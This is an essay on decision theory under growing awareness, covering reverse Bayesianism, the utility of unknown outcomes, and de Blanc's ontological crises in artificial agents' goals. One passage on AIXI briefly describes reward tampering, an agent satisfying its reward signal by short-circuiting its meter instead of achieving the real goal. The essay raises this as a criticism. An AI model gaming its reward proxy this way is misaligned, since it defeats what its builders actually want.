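In ordinary Bayesian learning, evidence rules out possibilities, but a discovery like that of America adds them. The earlier example of two medicines, each of which can work or fail, has four states. If a patient then develops a side effect that nobody had imagined, each medicine has three possible outcomes and there are nine states. The four old states remain, and in each of the five new ones at least one medicine causes the side effect.

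Karni and Vierø assume that the agent maximises expected utility both before and after the discovery, using whatever states and outcomes she knows of at the time. Two further conditions connect her old preferences with her new ones. The discovery must not change how she ranks gambles among the old outcomes at known odds. And if two acts do equally well in every new state, she must rank them as she did before she knew of those states. An agent meets these conditions if and only if she keeps her old utilities and, for any two old states $s$ and $t$ that she thought possible,

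$$\frac{P_{\text{new}}(s)}{P_{\text{new}}(t)} = \frac{P_{\text{old}}(s)}{P_{\text{old}}(t)}$$

Suppose she gave the four old states probabilities of 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4, and now gives the five new ones 0.2 in total. The old probabilities fall to 0.32, 0.08, 0.08 and 0.32, so the first state is still four times as probable as the second. Karni and Vierø call this *reverse Bayesianism*, because ordinary updating raises the probabilities of the remaining states in proportion when evidence rules others out, whereas here the old probabilities fall in proportion when new states are added. Wenmackers and Romeijn's food inspector followed the same rule when she added contaminated test strips to her hypotheses.

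The rule also lets an agent raise a probability from zero, which Bayes's theorem does not allow. French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, and the mosquitoes that carried yellow fever bred in the water. Doctors who had thought it impossible for the bowls to spread the disease could give that possibility some probability once they learned about the mosquitoes, while keeping the ratios between their other probabilities the same. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) later extended the theory to discoveries that also rule out some of the old states.

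But the theory does not determine how much probability the new states should get. The 0.2 above could have been 0.02 or 0.9. Karni and Vierø reply that Bayesian theory doesn't determine the prior either. The comparison is fair, but a standard Bayesian chooses a prior only once, whereas this agent has to make a similar choice after every discovery.

### When a discovery bears on old questions

Reverse Bayesianism is plausible when the discovery is irrelevant to the questions the agent was already asking, but in science it is often relevant. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, give the example of nineteenth-century physicists, who had not conceived of special relativity but could already ask whether the measured speed of light depends on how fast the observer is moving. Once Einstein proposed his theory, physicists had reason to change the relative probabilities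 of the two answers. Similarly, if our laboratory realises that strain in the crystal matters, and compound A is under more strain than compound B, it should change its relative confidence in A and B.

A defender of the rule could split the change into two steps. The agent first becomes aware of the new theory and keeps the old ratios, then revises them in light of the theory's relevance. Steele and Stefánsson consider this artificial, because nothing happens between the steps that could prompt the revision. They accept that the rule may be defensible in the limited settings its advocates have in mind, but deny that rationality requires it in general.

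The philosopher Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, gives a pair of cases that are harder to repair. In one, a guest is staying with Bob, who shares a flat with his landlord. She hears singing in the shower and thinks it equally likely to be Bob or the landlord. Then it occurs to her that there might be another tenant. In the other case, someone is about to see the toss of a fair ten pence coin and believes that the tails side always shows a lion. Then she learns that some of these coins show Stonehenge instead. With invented figures for the new probabilities, reasonable changes would be:

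| Case | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Singer in the shower | landlord 1/2, Bob 1/2 | landlord 1/3, Bob 1/3, other tenant 1/3 |
| Toss of the coin | heads 1/2, lion 1/2 | heads 1/2, lion 1/4, Stonehenge 1/4 |

The guest keeps Bob and the landlord equally probable, so the probability that the singer is a tenant rises from 1/2 to 2/3. Treating the coin the same way would make tails twice as likely as heads, which is absurd. Yet the two cases have the same form, because the guest had treated "Bob" and "a tenant" as equivalent, just as the other person had treated "lion" and "tails". A rule based only on the old probabilities and the logical relations between the possibilities therefore can't give the right answer in both cases.

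Mahtani thinks the difference comes from attitudes people already had towards possibilities they weren't consciously considering. A guest on her first visit would be only mildly surprised to meet another tenant, but one who knew the flat well would be astonished. This explanation is convincing for tenants and coins, but it helps much less with the discoveries that matter most here, because Mahtani sets aside cases that may involve radically new concepts. It is hard to see what attitude Columbus's contemporaries could have had towards quantum mechanics.

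Defenders have replied in different ways. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, distinguishes how an agent revises her picture of the possibilities from how she extends her beliefs to the new ones, and argues that we need a theory of the first before we can assess rules for the second. De Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, argues that orthodox Bayesianism doesn't need amending, because becoming aware of something is learning to make finer distinctions among possibilities that one's beliefs already covered. On this view, a guest who had left some probability for "someone else" could give part of it to the other tenant. Pettigrew tested whether the usual arguments for Bayesian updating extend to growing awareness, and found that arguments that support the same response to evidence support several different rules for growing awareness.

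Schipper (2025), in *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism*, shows that even an agent who accepts reverse Bayesianism may appear to violate it if she slightly doubts her prior. Suppose she is 99 per cent confident in a prior that gives some claim a probability of one half, and 1 per cent confident in a rival prior that gives it two-thirds. She always uses the prior in which she has most confidence. When she becomes aware of a new distinction, she can extend the first prior to cover it in 100 ways, each of which gets 0.99 per cent of her confidence. She extends the rival in only one way, which keeps its 1 per cent, so she switches to the rival. The result depends on her using a single prior. If she averaged over all of them, she would give the claim a probability of just over one half both before and after the change.

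### The utility of the unknown

None of this affects what an agent does before a discovery if she thinks that her list is complete. In their later theory, Karni and Vierø give her awareness of unawareness by adding an outcome $x$, which means "none of the above". It may stand for one unknown outcome, for many, or for nothing at all. With two medicines and two known outcomes, there are again nine states. Suppose the old medicine has been in use for so long that the agent rules out surprises from it, while the new one did better in trials but might have effects that nobody has imagined. Her probabilities might be:

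| | New medicine works | New medicine fails | New medicine causes *x* |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Old medicine works** | 0.48 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| **Old medicine fails** | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| **Old medicine causes *x*** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

She can describe four of these states completely. The other five contain $x$, so she can describe them only in part or not at all.

Karni and Vierø want to derive her probabilities and utilities from her choices, so they use only bets that someone could settle. A bet can pay a known outcome in any of the nine states. It can also pay $x$ in the five states that contain $x$, because in those states $x$ has been discovered and someone can deliver it. If both medicines simply worked, $x$ would still be unknown and nobody could deliver it. The theory therefore excludes bets that pay $x$ in any of the four describable states, including the bet that pays $x$ in every state.

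This exclusion makes utility harder to measure, because the usual method compares outcomes that the agent could have for certain. Karni and Vierø instead ask what she would want if something unknown turned up. They require that her answer not depend on what she would have received otherwise. Together with the usual conditions for expected utility, this gives

$$EU(f) = \sum_{s \in D} P(s)\,u(f(s)) + \sum_{s \in N} P(s)\,u^*(f(s))$$

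where $f$ is an act or a bet, $D$ contains the four describable states and $N$ the other five. The function $u^*$ agrees with $u$ about the known outcomes and adds one number, $u^*(x)$, the *utility of the unknown*.

Suppose that a cure has utility 100 and failure has utility 0. If the agent, supposing that something unknown had turned up, would be indifferent between having it and taking a 30 per cent chance of a cure with failure otherwise, then $u^*(x)$ is 30. An agent who dreads the unknown might be indifferent between certain failure and a gamble with equal chances of a cure and $x$, in which case $u^*(x)$ is −100. In both cases, $u^*(x)$ represents the agent's attitude to surprises in general rather than a forecast of any particular one.

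The old medicine has an expected utility of 60. The new one has 72 + 0.1 × $u^*(x)$, so she should take it unless $u^*(x)$ is below −120. If it is −150, she will take the old medicine even though she would rather bet on the new one to work. This combination of choices is evidence that she is aware of her unawareness. If she thought the medicines could only work or fail, betting on a medicine to work would be equivalent to taking it, provided the bet had the same outcomes. The test works only if the modeller has listed every known outcome, because fear of a familiar side effect left off the list would produce the same choices.

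### Discoveries that increase ignorance

When someone discovers what one instance of $x$ is, it is named and added to the known outcomes. A new $x$ then stands for whatever has still not been conceived, and the nine states become sixteen. The four describable states keep their probabilities in proportion to one another, and so do the five that contained $x$, each of which has now split into several. But the theory doesn't determine how probability shifts between the two groups, and thus how ignorant the agent feels after the discovery.

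Karni and Vierø measure this by her willingness to bet on further surprises. Each time explorers found an unsuspected region of the Earth, fewer regions remained to be found, so their sense of ignorance could shrink. The discovery of atoms and of the structure of DNA answered some old questions but also suggested that there was more to discover than scientists had believed. With invented figures, an agent who starts with a 10 per cent chance of surprise could respond in any of these ways:

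| Sense of ignorance | Old describable states | States with the new discovery, fully described | States with something still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the discovery | 0.90 | none | 0.10 |
| Shrinks | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Stays the same | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Grows | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

This improves on any model in which learning always reduces uncertainty. However, the theory only describes the three responses and does not determine which is reasonable. A laboratory that finds an unexpected electrical effect has to judge for itself whether the effect is an isolated curiosity or the first sign of a new field.

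The possibility of repeated discoveries also undermines Savage's idea of choosing one plan for everything. In Vierø (2021), *An intertemporal model of growing awareness*, an agent looks ahead over many periods but cannot write a complete plan, because she may face situations involving outcomes she can't yet describe. She has to use an estimate of her own future utility function. After a discovery she may abandon her plan while still believing it was right given what she knew when she made it.

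### Hoping for some surprises and fearing others

If $u^*(x)$ is a single number, an agent who welcomes surprises from one act must welcome them from every act. But people's attitudes to surprises vary from act to act. Vierø (2022), in *Lost in objective translation*, suggests that someone might expect good surprises from the use of AI in radiology and bad ones from its use in warfare. Drug companies have reason to hope for some unknown side effects. Sildenafil was in trials as a cardiovascular drug when researchers noticed the side effect that led Pfizer to sell it as Viagra.

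Vierø gives the example of a person deciding whether to have a COVID-19 vaccine. The known outcomes are being healthy and being sick, but the person also imagines an unknown effect that is good and another that is bad. For her, the two acts and four outcomes give 16 states. An outsider can distinguish only nine, because he can verify that something unforeseen has happened but not whether she finds it good or bad, so a bet on that could not be settled. Vierø gives conditions under which the person's choices still have an expected utility structure on the outsider's nine states, with different attitudes towards different unknowns.

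The extra freedom makes the model more realistic, but the model passes the test for a fixed utility only if someone records a value for the unknown in each line of research before the laboratory chooses which to pursue.

Walker and Dietz, who described the oil trader, treat caution about the unknown as part of the agent's attitude to acts she does not fully understand. Suppose a policymaker could remove the same amount of carbon dioxide from the air by building wind farms or by pouring iron into the ocean to feed plankton. She expects the same average benefit from both, but the benefit of the iron is more uncertain for reasons she can't spell out. If she always prefers the better understood option in such cases, she has what Walker and Dietz call *ignorance aversion*. She may then reasonably break Savage's postulates, whereas Karni and Vierø's agent still maximises expected utility. But Walker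 and Dietz's outcomes are all equivalent to sums of money, so their theory applies to an agent who does not know what could bring an outcome about, not to one who has never conceived of the outcome.

### A price for surprise

Halpern and colleagues use a similar idea to let the agent of their causal models expect surprises. She assigns each act $a$ a chance $\xi(a)$ of producing something that none of her models can explain. She also has a value $v^*$, which is her best guess at what it would be worth, over the whole future, to abandon her present beliefs because of such a surprise. In simplified form, the value of an act is

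$$V^*(a) = \xi(a)\,v^* + (1-\xi(a))\,V(a)$$

where $V(a)$ is the act's ordinary value if no surprise occurs. In the full model, $V(a)$ also allows for surprises in later periods.

Suppose a familiar line of research is worth 10 and has no chance of producing a surprise. An unfamiliar line has an ordinary value of only 4 but a 20 per cent chance of a surprise. It is worth 0.2 × $v^*$ + 0.8 × 4, which exceeds 10 only if $v^*$ is more than 34. The threshold depends heavily on the chance of a surprise:

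| Chance of a surprise from the unfamiliar line | Value of a surprise needed to justify it |
|---|---|
| 50% | more than 16 |
| 20% | more than 34 |
| 10% | more than 64 |
| 1% | more than 604 |

The threshold also rises with the value of the familiar line. If that line were worth 20, a surprise with a 20 per cent chance of occurring would have to be worth more than 84. Halpern and colleagues note that surprises are therefore attractive mainly when the known options are poor. A laboratory with a productive method may have little reason to leave it, even if its researchers know that their theories are incomplete.

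The agent revises $\xi$ as results come in. A laboratory that values a surprise at 50 will start on the unfamiliar line if it puts $\xi$ at 20 per cent, and will go back to the familiar one if several dull results lower $\xi$ to 10 per cent. An agent with a positive $\xi$ can also test a belief she is otherwise certain of, so she may avoid getting stuck as the tribe did with its ritual.

The formula thus gives a maximiser a reason to explore where she can't say what she might find, even if she doesn't value novelty for its own sake. She can write down the numbers in the formula beforehand, but it is difficult to find any basis for them.

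### Where the numbers could come from

A laboratory could estimate the chance of a surprise from its own record, as it could with its doubt about the two rules. Statisticians have studied a related problem, in which a naturalist samples animals and wants to know how likely the next one is to belong to a new species. Karni and Vierø discuss a rule that goes back to the nineteenth-century mathematician Augustus De Morgan, by which the chance is

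$$\frac{1}{N+t+1}$$

after $N$ observations of $t$ different species. I. J. Good, who proved the theorem about free information, published another estimate in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. It is the share of observations so far that belong to species seen exactly once.

These rules can give very different estimates. Suppose 100 experiments have produced 90 different kinds of result. By De Morgan's rule, the chance that the next result will be of a new kind is 1 in 191, or about 0.5 per cent. At least 80 of the 90 kinds must have appeared exactly once, so Good's estimate is at least 80 per cent. Good's is clearly the better guide here, since nearly every experiment has produced something new. A track record can therefore support a figure for $\xi$, but only with some assumption about how the future resembles the past. Such an assumption is harder to justify for a laboratory than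 for the naturalist, who keeps sampling the same forest, because researchers choose new experiments partly for how they differ from the old ones.

The record may also be incomplete because people do not always recognise a surprise. In 1890 Arthur Goodspeed and William Jennings accidentally made an X-ray photograph in Philadelphia. They understood what it was only after Wilhelm Röntgen announced the discovery of X-rays almost six years later, so anyone counting surprises in 1891 would have dismissed the photograph as a spoiled plate.

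Estimating $v^*$ is harder still. Suppose a laboratory has had 50 surprises, of which 49 were worth 5 each and one was worth 2,000. The average is 44.9, which is enough to justify the unfamiliar line at a chance of 20 per cent. Without the one great success, the average is 5, which is far too low. Records of discovery probably often look like this, with many contaminated samples and minor oddities and very few successes like Viagra. A laboratory will underestimate $v^*$ if it has not yet had its great success, and overestimate it if it studies only famous discoveries.

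A defender can answer that all subjective probabilities and utilities involve judgement. A laboratory that chooses the unfamiliar line in the example has committed itself to a $v^*$ above 34. If it uses the same figure next month, it must also accept a line with the same chance of surprise and an ordinary value of 5, since that line is worth more than 10.8. The figure therefore constrains later choices, so it is not arbitrary in the way that a utility function copied from the behaviour would be. The laboratory may not need an exact figure, only a judgement about whether a surprise would plausibly be worth more than 34. If its guesses range from 100 to 1,000, they all favour the unfamiliar line.

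That makes the laboratory consistent, but it doesn't make $v^*$ accurate. The laboratory can use evidence about Rule 1 to correct its probability for Rule 1, but its only evidence about the value of the next surprise comes from earlier surprises, which are now known outcomes. It has to assume that future surprises will resemble past ones in value, even though it can't say how they will resemble them in anything else. This assumption may be reasonable for a drug company that has tested thousands of compounds, but it has much less support in a field that has existed for five years.

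### Popper's argument that nobody can predict future knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper gave a well-known argument that could seem to rule out such estimates altogether. In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he directed it against people who claimed to have found laws of historical development. In outline:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
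2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.

The argument depends mainly on premise 2, which has two kinds of support. The simpler is that a person who could state tomorrow's discovery today would already have made it. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre illustrated this with someone in the Stone Age who predicts that somebody will invent the wheel. When his companion asks what a wheel is, he has to explain it, and in doing so he invents it. The more technical support comes from Popper, who argued that no predictor, human or machine, can work out all its own future results in advance, because it would complete some of the predictions only after the results had arrived. He thought the same was true of a whole society of predictors.

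Both considerations concern the content of a discovery. A laboratory can give a 20 per cent chance to "a result that is not on our list" without making the discovery early or working out its own future beliefs, because it has not described the result. Popper said that his argument did not exclude every kind of social prediction, and it seems to allow estimates of how often surprises occur.

Popper's argument implies that the laboratory cannot calculate $v^*$ as an ordinary expected utility, because it cannot describe the discoveries that it would have to value. It can still give $v^*$ a number, but only by making a guess about surprises in general, based on the records of earlier ones.

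### Kauffman's argument that nobody can list the possibilities

The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman goes further and denies that we can give probabilities to such novelties. He developed the argument in books from *Investigations* (2000) onwards and in a 2012 paper with Giuseppe Longo and Maël Montévil. One of his examples is a screwdriver, which people can use to turn screws, open a tin of paint, wedge a door or, tied to a stick, spear a fish. There seems to be no complete list of its uses, and no procedure for generating one, because new uses depend on objects and purposes that may not exist yet.

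Old parts can also acquire new uses as species evolve. In Kauffman's account, the swim bladder, which lets many fish control their depth, evolved from the lungs of earlier fish. Once swim bladders existed, a worm or bacterium could evolve to live in them. Kauffman thinks that nobody could have listed these possibilities beforehand. He contrasts them with a thousand tosses of a coin, where we don't know the result but can specify all $2^{1000}$ possible sequences and give each a probability. Where we can't specify the possibilities, he argues, we have no sample space and therefore no probabilities.

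The conclusion holds for individual novelties. Nobody in the age of lungfish could have given a probability to "a worm will live in a swim bladder" without the concept of a swim bladder. But surprise as such can still have a probability. "The result is on our list" and "the result is not on our list" together cover every case, so they form a sample space with two members. In Karni and Vierø's theory, $x$ provides this, and the mathematics of probability does not require dividing it further.

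Kauffman's argument is more damaging to the estimates a laboratory would put on those two members. We can derive a coin's chance of landing heads from its symmetry or from a long series of similar tosses, but there is no comparable symmetry between the known and the unknown. And if each novelty makes others possible, as the swim bladder did for the worm, the rate of surprise may change every time a surprise occurs. The frequency of surprises in a laboratory's old records is therefore least reliable just after an important discovery, when the laboratory has the most reason to expect more.

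## Whether a utility function can stay fixed while concepts change

When Karni and Vierø's agent makes a discovery, she adds outcomes to her list but keeps her utilities for the old ones. This works only while the old descriptions still have a clear meaning. Suppose a laboratory in 1900 has a contract to produce the purest neon it can. Chemists then believed that all atoms of an element were identical, so they took "contains only neon" and "contains only identical atoms" to describe the same samples of neon. The laboratory later learns about isotopes, which are atoms of one element that differ in mass. About 90 per cent of ordinary neon is neon-20, and nearly all the rest is the heavier neon-22. A sample of ordinary neon with no other elements in it therefore fits the first description but not the second, and the contract does not specify which one counts.

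An agent's *ontology* is the set of concepts in which it describes the world and states its goals. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), Peter de Blanc says an agent faces an *ontological crisis* when its old goal may have no clear meaning in its new ontology. In his example, an artificial agent has to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it understands in terms of how atoms move. It then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not fundamental and may not appear at all.

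If the laboratory has to choose what "pure" will mean from now on, its findings have changed its utility function.

### De Blanc's map between ontologies

De Blanc's solution is to find a function φ that assigns each state in the new ontology to a state in the old one. The new utility function is then

$$U'(x) = U(\phi(x))$$

The agent values a new state by finding the corresponding old state and using its utility. The correspondence is often inexact, so φ may match a new state to several old ones, each with a probability. The new state's utility is then the probability-weighted average of theirs.

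His method for finding φ applies to models with a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the world moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the act and the previous state, and the agent receives a sensory signal with probabilities that depend on the new state. De Blanc wants φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on what anyone calls the states. If the models have nearly the same structure, φ should match their states nearly one to one. He therefore looks for φ together with a map ψ in the other direction, so that each model can simulate the other:

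1. Take a state in the new model and use φ to translate it into the old one.
2. Use the old model to predict the result of an act.
3. Translate that prediction back with ψ.
4. Compare it with the new model's own prediction.

He makes the same comparison starting from the old model, and also compares the sensory signals that the models predict. The best pair of maps minimises the total mismatch:

$$\sum_{x}\left[D(T_1^x \,\|\, \psi T_0^x \phi) + D(T_0^x \,\|\, \phi T_1^x \psi)\right] + D(A_1 \,\|\, A_0\phi) + D(A_0 \,\|\, A_1\psi)$$

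Here $T_0^x$ and $T_1^x$ are tables of the old and new models' probabilities of moving between states after act $x$, and $A_0$ and $A_1$ are tables of the models' probabilities of sensory signals. $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another.

De Blanc tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places. The agent can step left or right, it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it learns that there are five places. De Blanc's program started with random mappings between the old and new places and improved them by small changes. The best result of ten runs matched the ends with the ends, the new second place with the old second, and the new fourth with the old third. It divided the new middle place about equally between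 the old second and third. The new utility function gives 1 to the right end and 0 to every other place, as most people would expect.

The right end is an easy case because the agent can see when it is there. Suppose the goal were the third place from the left, which in the old corridor was also the second from the right. In the new corridor these are different places. De Blanc's map gives a utility of 1 to the fourth place from the left, which is now the second from the right, and about 0.5 to the third. An agent that kept counting from the left would go to the third place.

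### Two translations of the neon contract

The laboratory faces the same kind of choice. Suppose the contract pays one unit for each percentage point of purity, and the laboratory can deliver either of two batches. An "element map" counts every neon atom as pure, while an "isotope map" counts only atoms of the most common isotope in the sample.

| Batch | Composition | Utility by the element map | Utility by the isotope map |
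|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neon | 90% neon-20, 10% neon-22 | 100 | 90 |
| Neon-20 with some helium | 96% neon-20, 4% helium | 96 | 96 |

The element map ranks the ordinary neon higher, and the isotope map ranks the other batch higher. The laboratory's past choices don't show which map to use, because both maps rank samples of ordinary neon with small amounts of impurity in the same order. The right map depends on why the customer wants neon. A lamp maker needs the element map, while a physicist who wants to weigh a neon atom needs the isotope map.

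De Blanc's method cannot take this into account, because the utility function does not appear in the quantity it minimises. The lamp maker and the physicist have the same old and new models, so the method would give them the same map. It would probably be the element map, since ordinary chemical tests barely distinguish the isotopes. The method also assumes that the agent's sensors stay the same, whereas physicists discovered the isotopes of neon with a new kind of instrument. De Blanc lists new sensors among the problems he leaves open, and describes the method as ad hoc and too slow for large ontologies.

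Early readers raised further doubts in the discussion *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*. One agreed that the problem was important but thought specific algorithms were premature because choosing an ontology raised so many hard philosophical questions. Another saw no reason to use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which gives different results depending on which distribution comes first.

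Even a reasonable map can make the new goal too coarse. Suppose the old theory recognised only five grades of purity, each covering 20 percentage points. If the map sends every sample to its old grade, the laboratory gains no utility by improving a sample from 81 to 99 per cent. A probabilistic φ can smooth out the jumps between grades. Another remedy is to choose the smoothest or simplest of the new utility functions that have the right average within each old grade. But the preference for smoothness or simplicity is an extra assumption about what the laboratory wants.

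*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) gives a stricter definition of translation. Each ontology describes a thing by a list of numbers, one for each feature, and a *linear ontology translation* is a linear function that turns the new list into the old one in every case. The neon example has such a translation, because the old "share of neon" is the share of neon-20 plus the share of neon-22. This supports the element map if "neon" always meant whatever the old chemical tests would have counted as neon. The physicist could reply that she had always meant identical atoms and used the chemical test only because she thought it detected them.

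### The argument from conceptual change

The neon case suggests a general argument that a discoverer's utility function cannot stay fixed.

1. Some discoveries change the concepts in which researchers describe the world.
2. Researchers state their goals in those concepts.
3. The old goal and the new theory together do not determine how to translate the goal.
4. Researchers who make such discoveries therefore have to revise their goals, and cannot simply apply them.

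Premise 1 is true, but it covers only some research. When Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, they did not change what counted as a proof of it. Similarly, a laboratory that discovers a superconductor with a higher critical temperature can rank it on the scale it already uses.

Premise 2 is true of the neon contract as the laboratory wrote it. But the lamp maker's underlying goal was a lamp that glows the right colour, which she can state without any theory of atoms. She uses the element map to apply a goal she already had. The argument works only for goals that depend entirely on the old theory, and these are probably more common in basic research than in engineering. Someone who wants to know what matter is made of has no separate product, like a lamp, by which to judge the answer.

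Premise 3 holds in some cases and not in others. A new theory often includes a translation of the old concepts. Special relativity, for example, has a rule for combining velocities that agrees closely with the old rule at low speeds, so an engineer with a goal about the speed of trains does not have to choose a translation. In the neon case, the theory allows two translations. In the worst case, the new theory has nothing that matches the old concept. Many nineteenth-century physicists wanted to measure the Earth's speed through the ether, the medium they thought carried light. Relativity does not include an ether, so it has no quantity that corresponds to that speed. De Blanc's method would still produce the map with the smallest mismatch, but it is hard to see why a physicist should adopt the resulting goal.

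A cautious researcher can sometimes avoid choosing a translation by acting on new knowledge only when the result is clearly better in the old terms. If the laboratory could also make a batch of 98 per cent neon-20 and 2 per cent neon-22, that batch would score 100 by the element map and 98 by the isotope map. No other batch scores higher than it on either map, so the laboratory can deliver it without deciding what "pure" means. If the laboratory has only the original two batches, this policy does not rank them. The laboratory has kept its old goal, but its preferences are no longer complete, and completeness is one of the conditions that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem requires.

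A director who does not understand isotopes could also keep her old goal and rely on a specialist who does. But she can't fully check his advice, and his choice between the two batches may reflect what he wants. If she learns the concepts herself, she can distinguish outcomes that she had never compared, and has to decide whether she cares about the difference. Her old preferences are then no longer enough to rank everything she can describe, although her values don't necessarily have to change, since she may decide that she doesn't care.

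### Scientific aims that changed with theories

The philosopher Larry Laudan argued in *Science and Values* (1984) that the aims of science as a whole have changed in response to its results. *Normative Naturalism and Epistemic Relativism* (Freedman, 2006) describes Laudan's *reticulated model*, which has three parts: theories, methods and aims. Scientists can use any two of them to criticise the third, and none is permanently more basic than the others.

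Iranzo's *Epistemic Values in Science* (1995) describes two of Laudan's historical cases. In the eighteenth century, most natural philosophers thought that science should not postulate things nobody could observe. David Hartley, Georges-Louis Le Sage and Roger Boscovich persisted in doing so despite criticism. In the nineteenth century, John Herschel and William Whewell argued that this official aim conflicted with the theories scientists actually preferred, and openly defended unobservable entities. In the second case, the followers of Descartes wanted physics to be intelligible and objected that Newton's gravity acted at a distance. By the 1740s they could not show convincingly that one body pushing another was any more intelligible. Laudan concludes that it had become more reasonable to give up the aim.

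A defender of fixed utility can explain the Cartesian case as a change in belief rather than aim. Natural philosophers may have still preferred an intelligible theory but lost confidence that they would ever find one. If they came to give that outcome a probability of zero, it would add nothing to any act's expected utility and so stop affecting their choices, however much they valued it. Hartley's case allows a similar explanation if people had avoided unobservable entities only because they thought theories about them were unreliable. The history alone does not show whether scientists changed what they wanted or what they believed about how to get it.

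Laudan's cases also do not show that scientists must change an aim when it conflicts with successful theories. Iranzo points out, and Laudan accepts, that they can keep the aim and change their theories or methods instead. *Review of Larry Laudan, Science and Values* criticises Laudan for calling for extensive empirical research into aims but mostly offering traditional philosophical analysis.

Laudan also thought it irrational to pursue an aim that one believes to be unachievable. Cíntora (1999), in *Critical Comments on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Aims*, replies that people can reasonably pursue an ideal they will never reach, such as the whole truth about a subject, if they can get closer to it. A scientist whose utility function gives some value to partial truths can use it to choose among projects that will all fall short of the ideal, and the function doesn't have to change when she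 realises that the ideal is out of reach. She couldn't choose among them with a function that gives 1 to the whole truth and 0 to everything else, because they would all get 0.

Freedman doubts that the rules for changing aims stay fixed when the aims change. The rule "abandon any aim that cannot be realised" is a kind of aim, so if scientists' aims change with their theories and methods, this rule may change too.

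### Goals that do not depend on the theory

One way to keep a utility function fixed is to define it on the agent's experience. AIXI, the idealised agent that maximises expected reward, gets its utility from a reward signal, so it can replace its whole picture of the world without reinterpreting the signal. Halpern and colleagues do something similar in their causal models, where they think it reasonable, though not essential, to assume that the agent can always observe the variable representing her utility. She can then discover that she was wrong about what causes her utility without having to redefine it.

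This gives a fixed utility, but often the wrong one. De Blanc rejects the approach because an agent's builders care about what it does to the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy for that. A superconductor laboratory that valued only a zero reading on its resistance meter could do as well by short-circuiting the meter as by making a superconductor.

Another way is to use features general enough to apply under any theory. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn argued that successive theories can be incommensurable, or without a common measure, but he did not think this made them incomparable. Ernan McMullin explains in *Rationality and Paradigm Change in Science* that scientists can still compare such theories by the values they expect a good theory to have, such as accuracy, simplicity and fruitfulness. But Kuhn held that people who share these values can apply them differently. Two physicists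 may both want accuracy and simplicity and still disagree about how much accuracy to give up for a simpler theory. The values become a utility function only when someone specifies how to measure and weigh them, and a new theory can reopen those questions by changing what looks simple.

### Uncertainty about the right translation

A laboratory that does not know which translation is right could give each one a probability. De Blanc suggests something like this when he imagines a designer who translates an agent's utility function into many possible ontologies before turning it on. If the neon laboratory gives the isotope map a probability $q$, ordinary neon has an expected utility of $100(1-q) + 90q$, compared with 96 for the other batch, so the laboratory should deliver ordinary neon if $q$ is below 40 per cent.

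This keeps the utility function fixed, because a single function, specified in advance, covers every combination of batch and translation. The maximising model then works as it did for Rule 1 and Rule 2. If the customer is available, the laboratory can also calculate the value of asking her which kind of purity she wants.

The method requires a common scale for the two kinds of purity. If a percentage point of isotopic purity is worth ten times as much as a percentage point of chemical purity, the threshold falls from 40 per cent to about 6 per cent. More seriously, someone has to list the possible translations. In 1900 the laboratory could not have given isotopic purity a probability, because it had no concept of an isotope. It could have reserved some probability for "a meaning we have not thought of", but it would then have needed some utility for each batch under that unknown meaning.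 When researchers translate their own goals, there may be no customer to ask, so it is unclear what would count as evidence for one translation over another.

### Preferences over events

The most radical reply is to stop defining utility on complete descriptions of the world. Abram Demski (2020) argues for this in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, using the *Jeffrey–Bolker framework*, which combines Richard Jeffrey's decision theory with axioms by the mathematician Ethan Bolker. Demski argues against a view he calls *reductive utility*, which holds that a rational agent has a computable utility function over the possible physical configurations of the universe. Under this view, an agent who changed her theory of physics would have to replace the entire domain of her utility function.

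In the Jeffrey–Bolker framework, the agent has probabilities and utilities for *events*, which are things she can think about, such as "the sample is pure neon". Tables and chairs can appear in events as readily as quarks. She never needs a complete description of the world, because it may always be possible to describe an event in more detail. Her utilities must only fit together. If events $X$ and $Y$ cannot both happen, then

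$$U(X \text{ or } Y) = \frac{P(X)\,U(X) + P(Y)\,U(Y)}{P(X) + P(Y)}$$

so the utility of "X or Y" is the average of the two utilities, weighted by probability.

Suppose the laboratory gave "the sample is pure neon" a utility of 100 before it learned about isotopes. The discovery divides this event into "pure neon, ordinary mixture" and "pure neon, one isotope only", and the laboratory thinks a sample of pure neon has a 99 per cent chance of being the ordinary mixture. If it does not care about isotopes, it can keep the old event's utility at 100 by giving both new events 100. If it does care, it can still keep the old utility by giving them 99 and 199 respectively, since 0.99 × 99 + 0.01 × 199 = 100.

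The framework thus lets an agent keep her old preferences while learning to make finer distinctions, so she doesn't have to rebuild the whole function. But it permits both the lamp maker's translation and the physicist's without favouring either, so the laboratory still has to decide how much it cares about isotopes. It also helps less when a discovery removes a concept instead of dividing it, as with the ether.

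Demski's further objection to reductive utility concerns goals with no deadline. Suppose an agent gets 10 if it ever presses a button and −10 if it never does. No program can calculate this utility from a complete history of the world, because if the button is never pressed, the program will search the history forever. The agent can still choose sensibly, as long as it assigns a probability to ever pressing the button and updates that probability as time passes. A research goal such as "somebody eventually proves the conjecture" is of the same kind.

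Demski prefers a version based on logical induction, the market in mathematical sentences. The agent may revise her expected utilities in any way that does not make her too easy to exploit, and they need not be averages of any underlying utility function. Her preferences still constrain one another at any given time, but no utility function fixed before the research determines what she will want after it.

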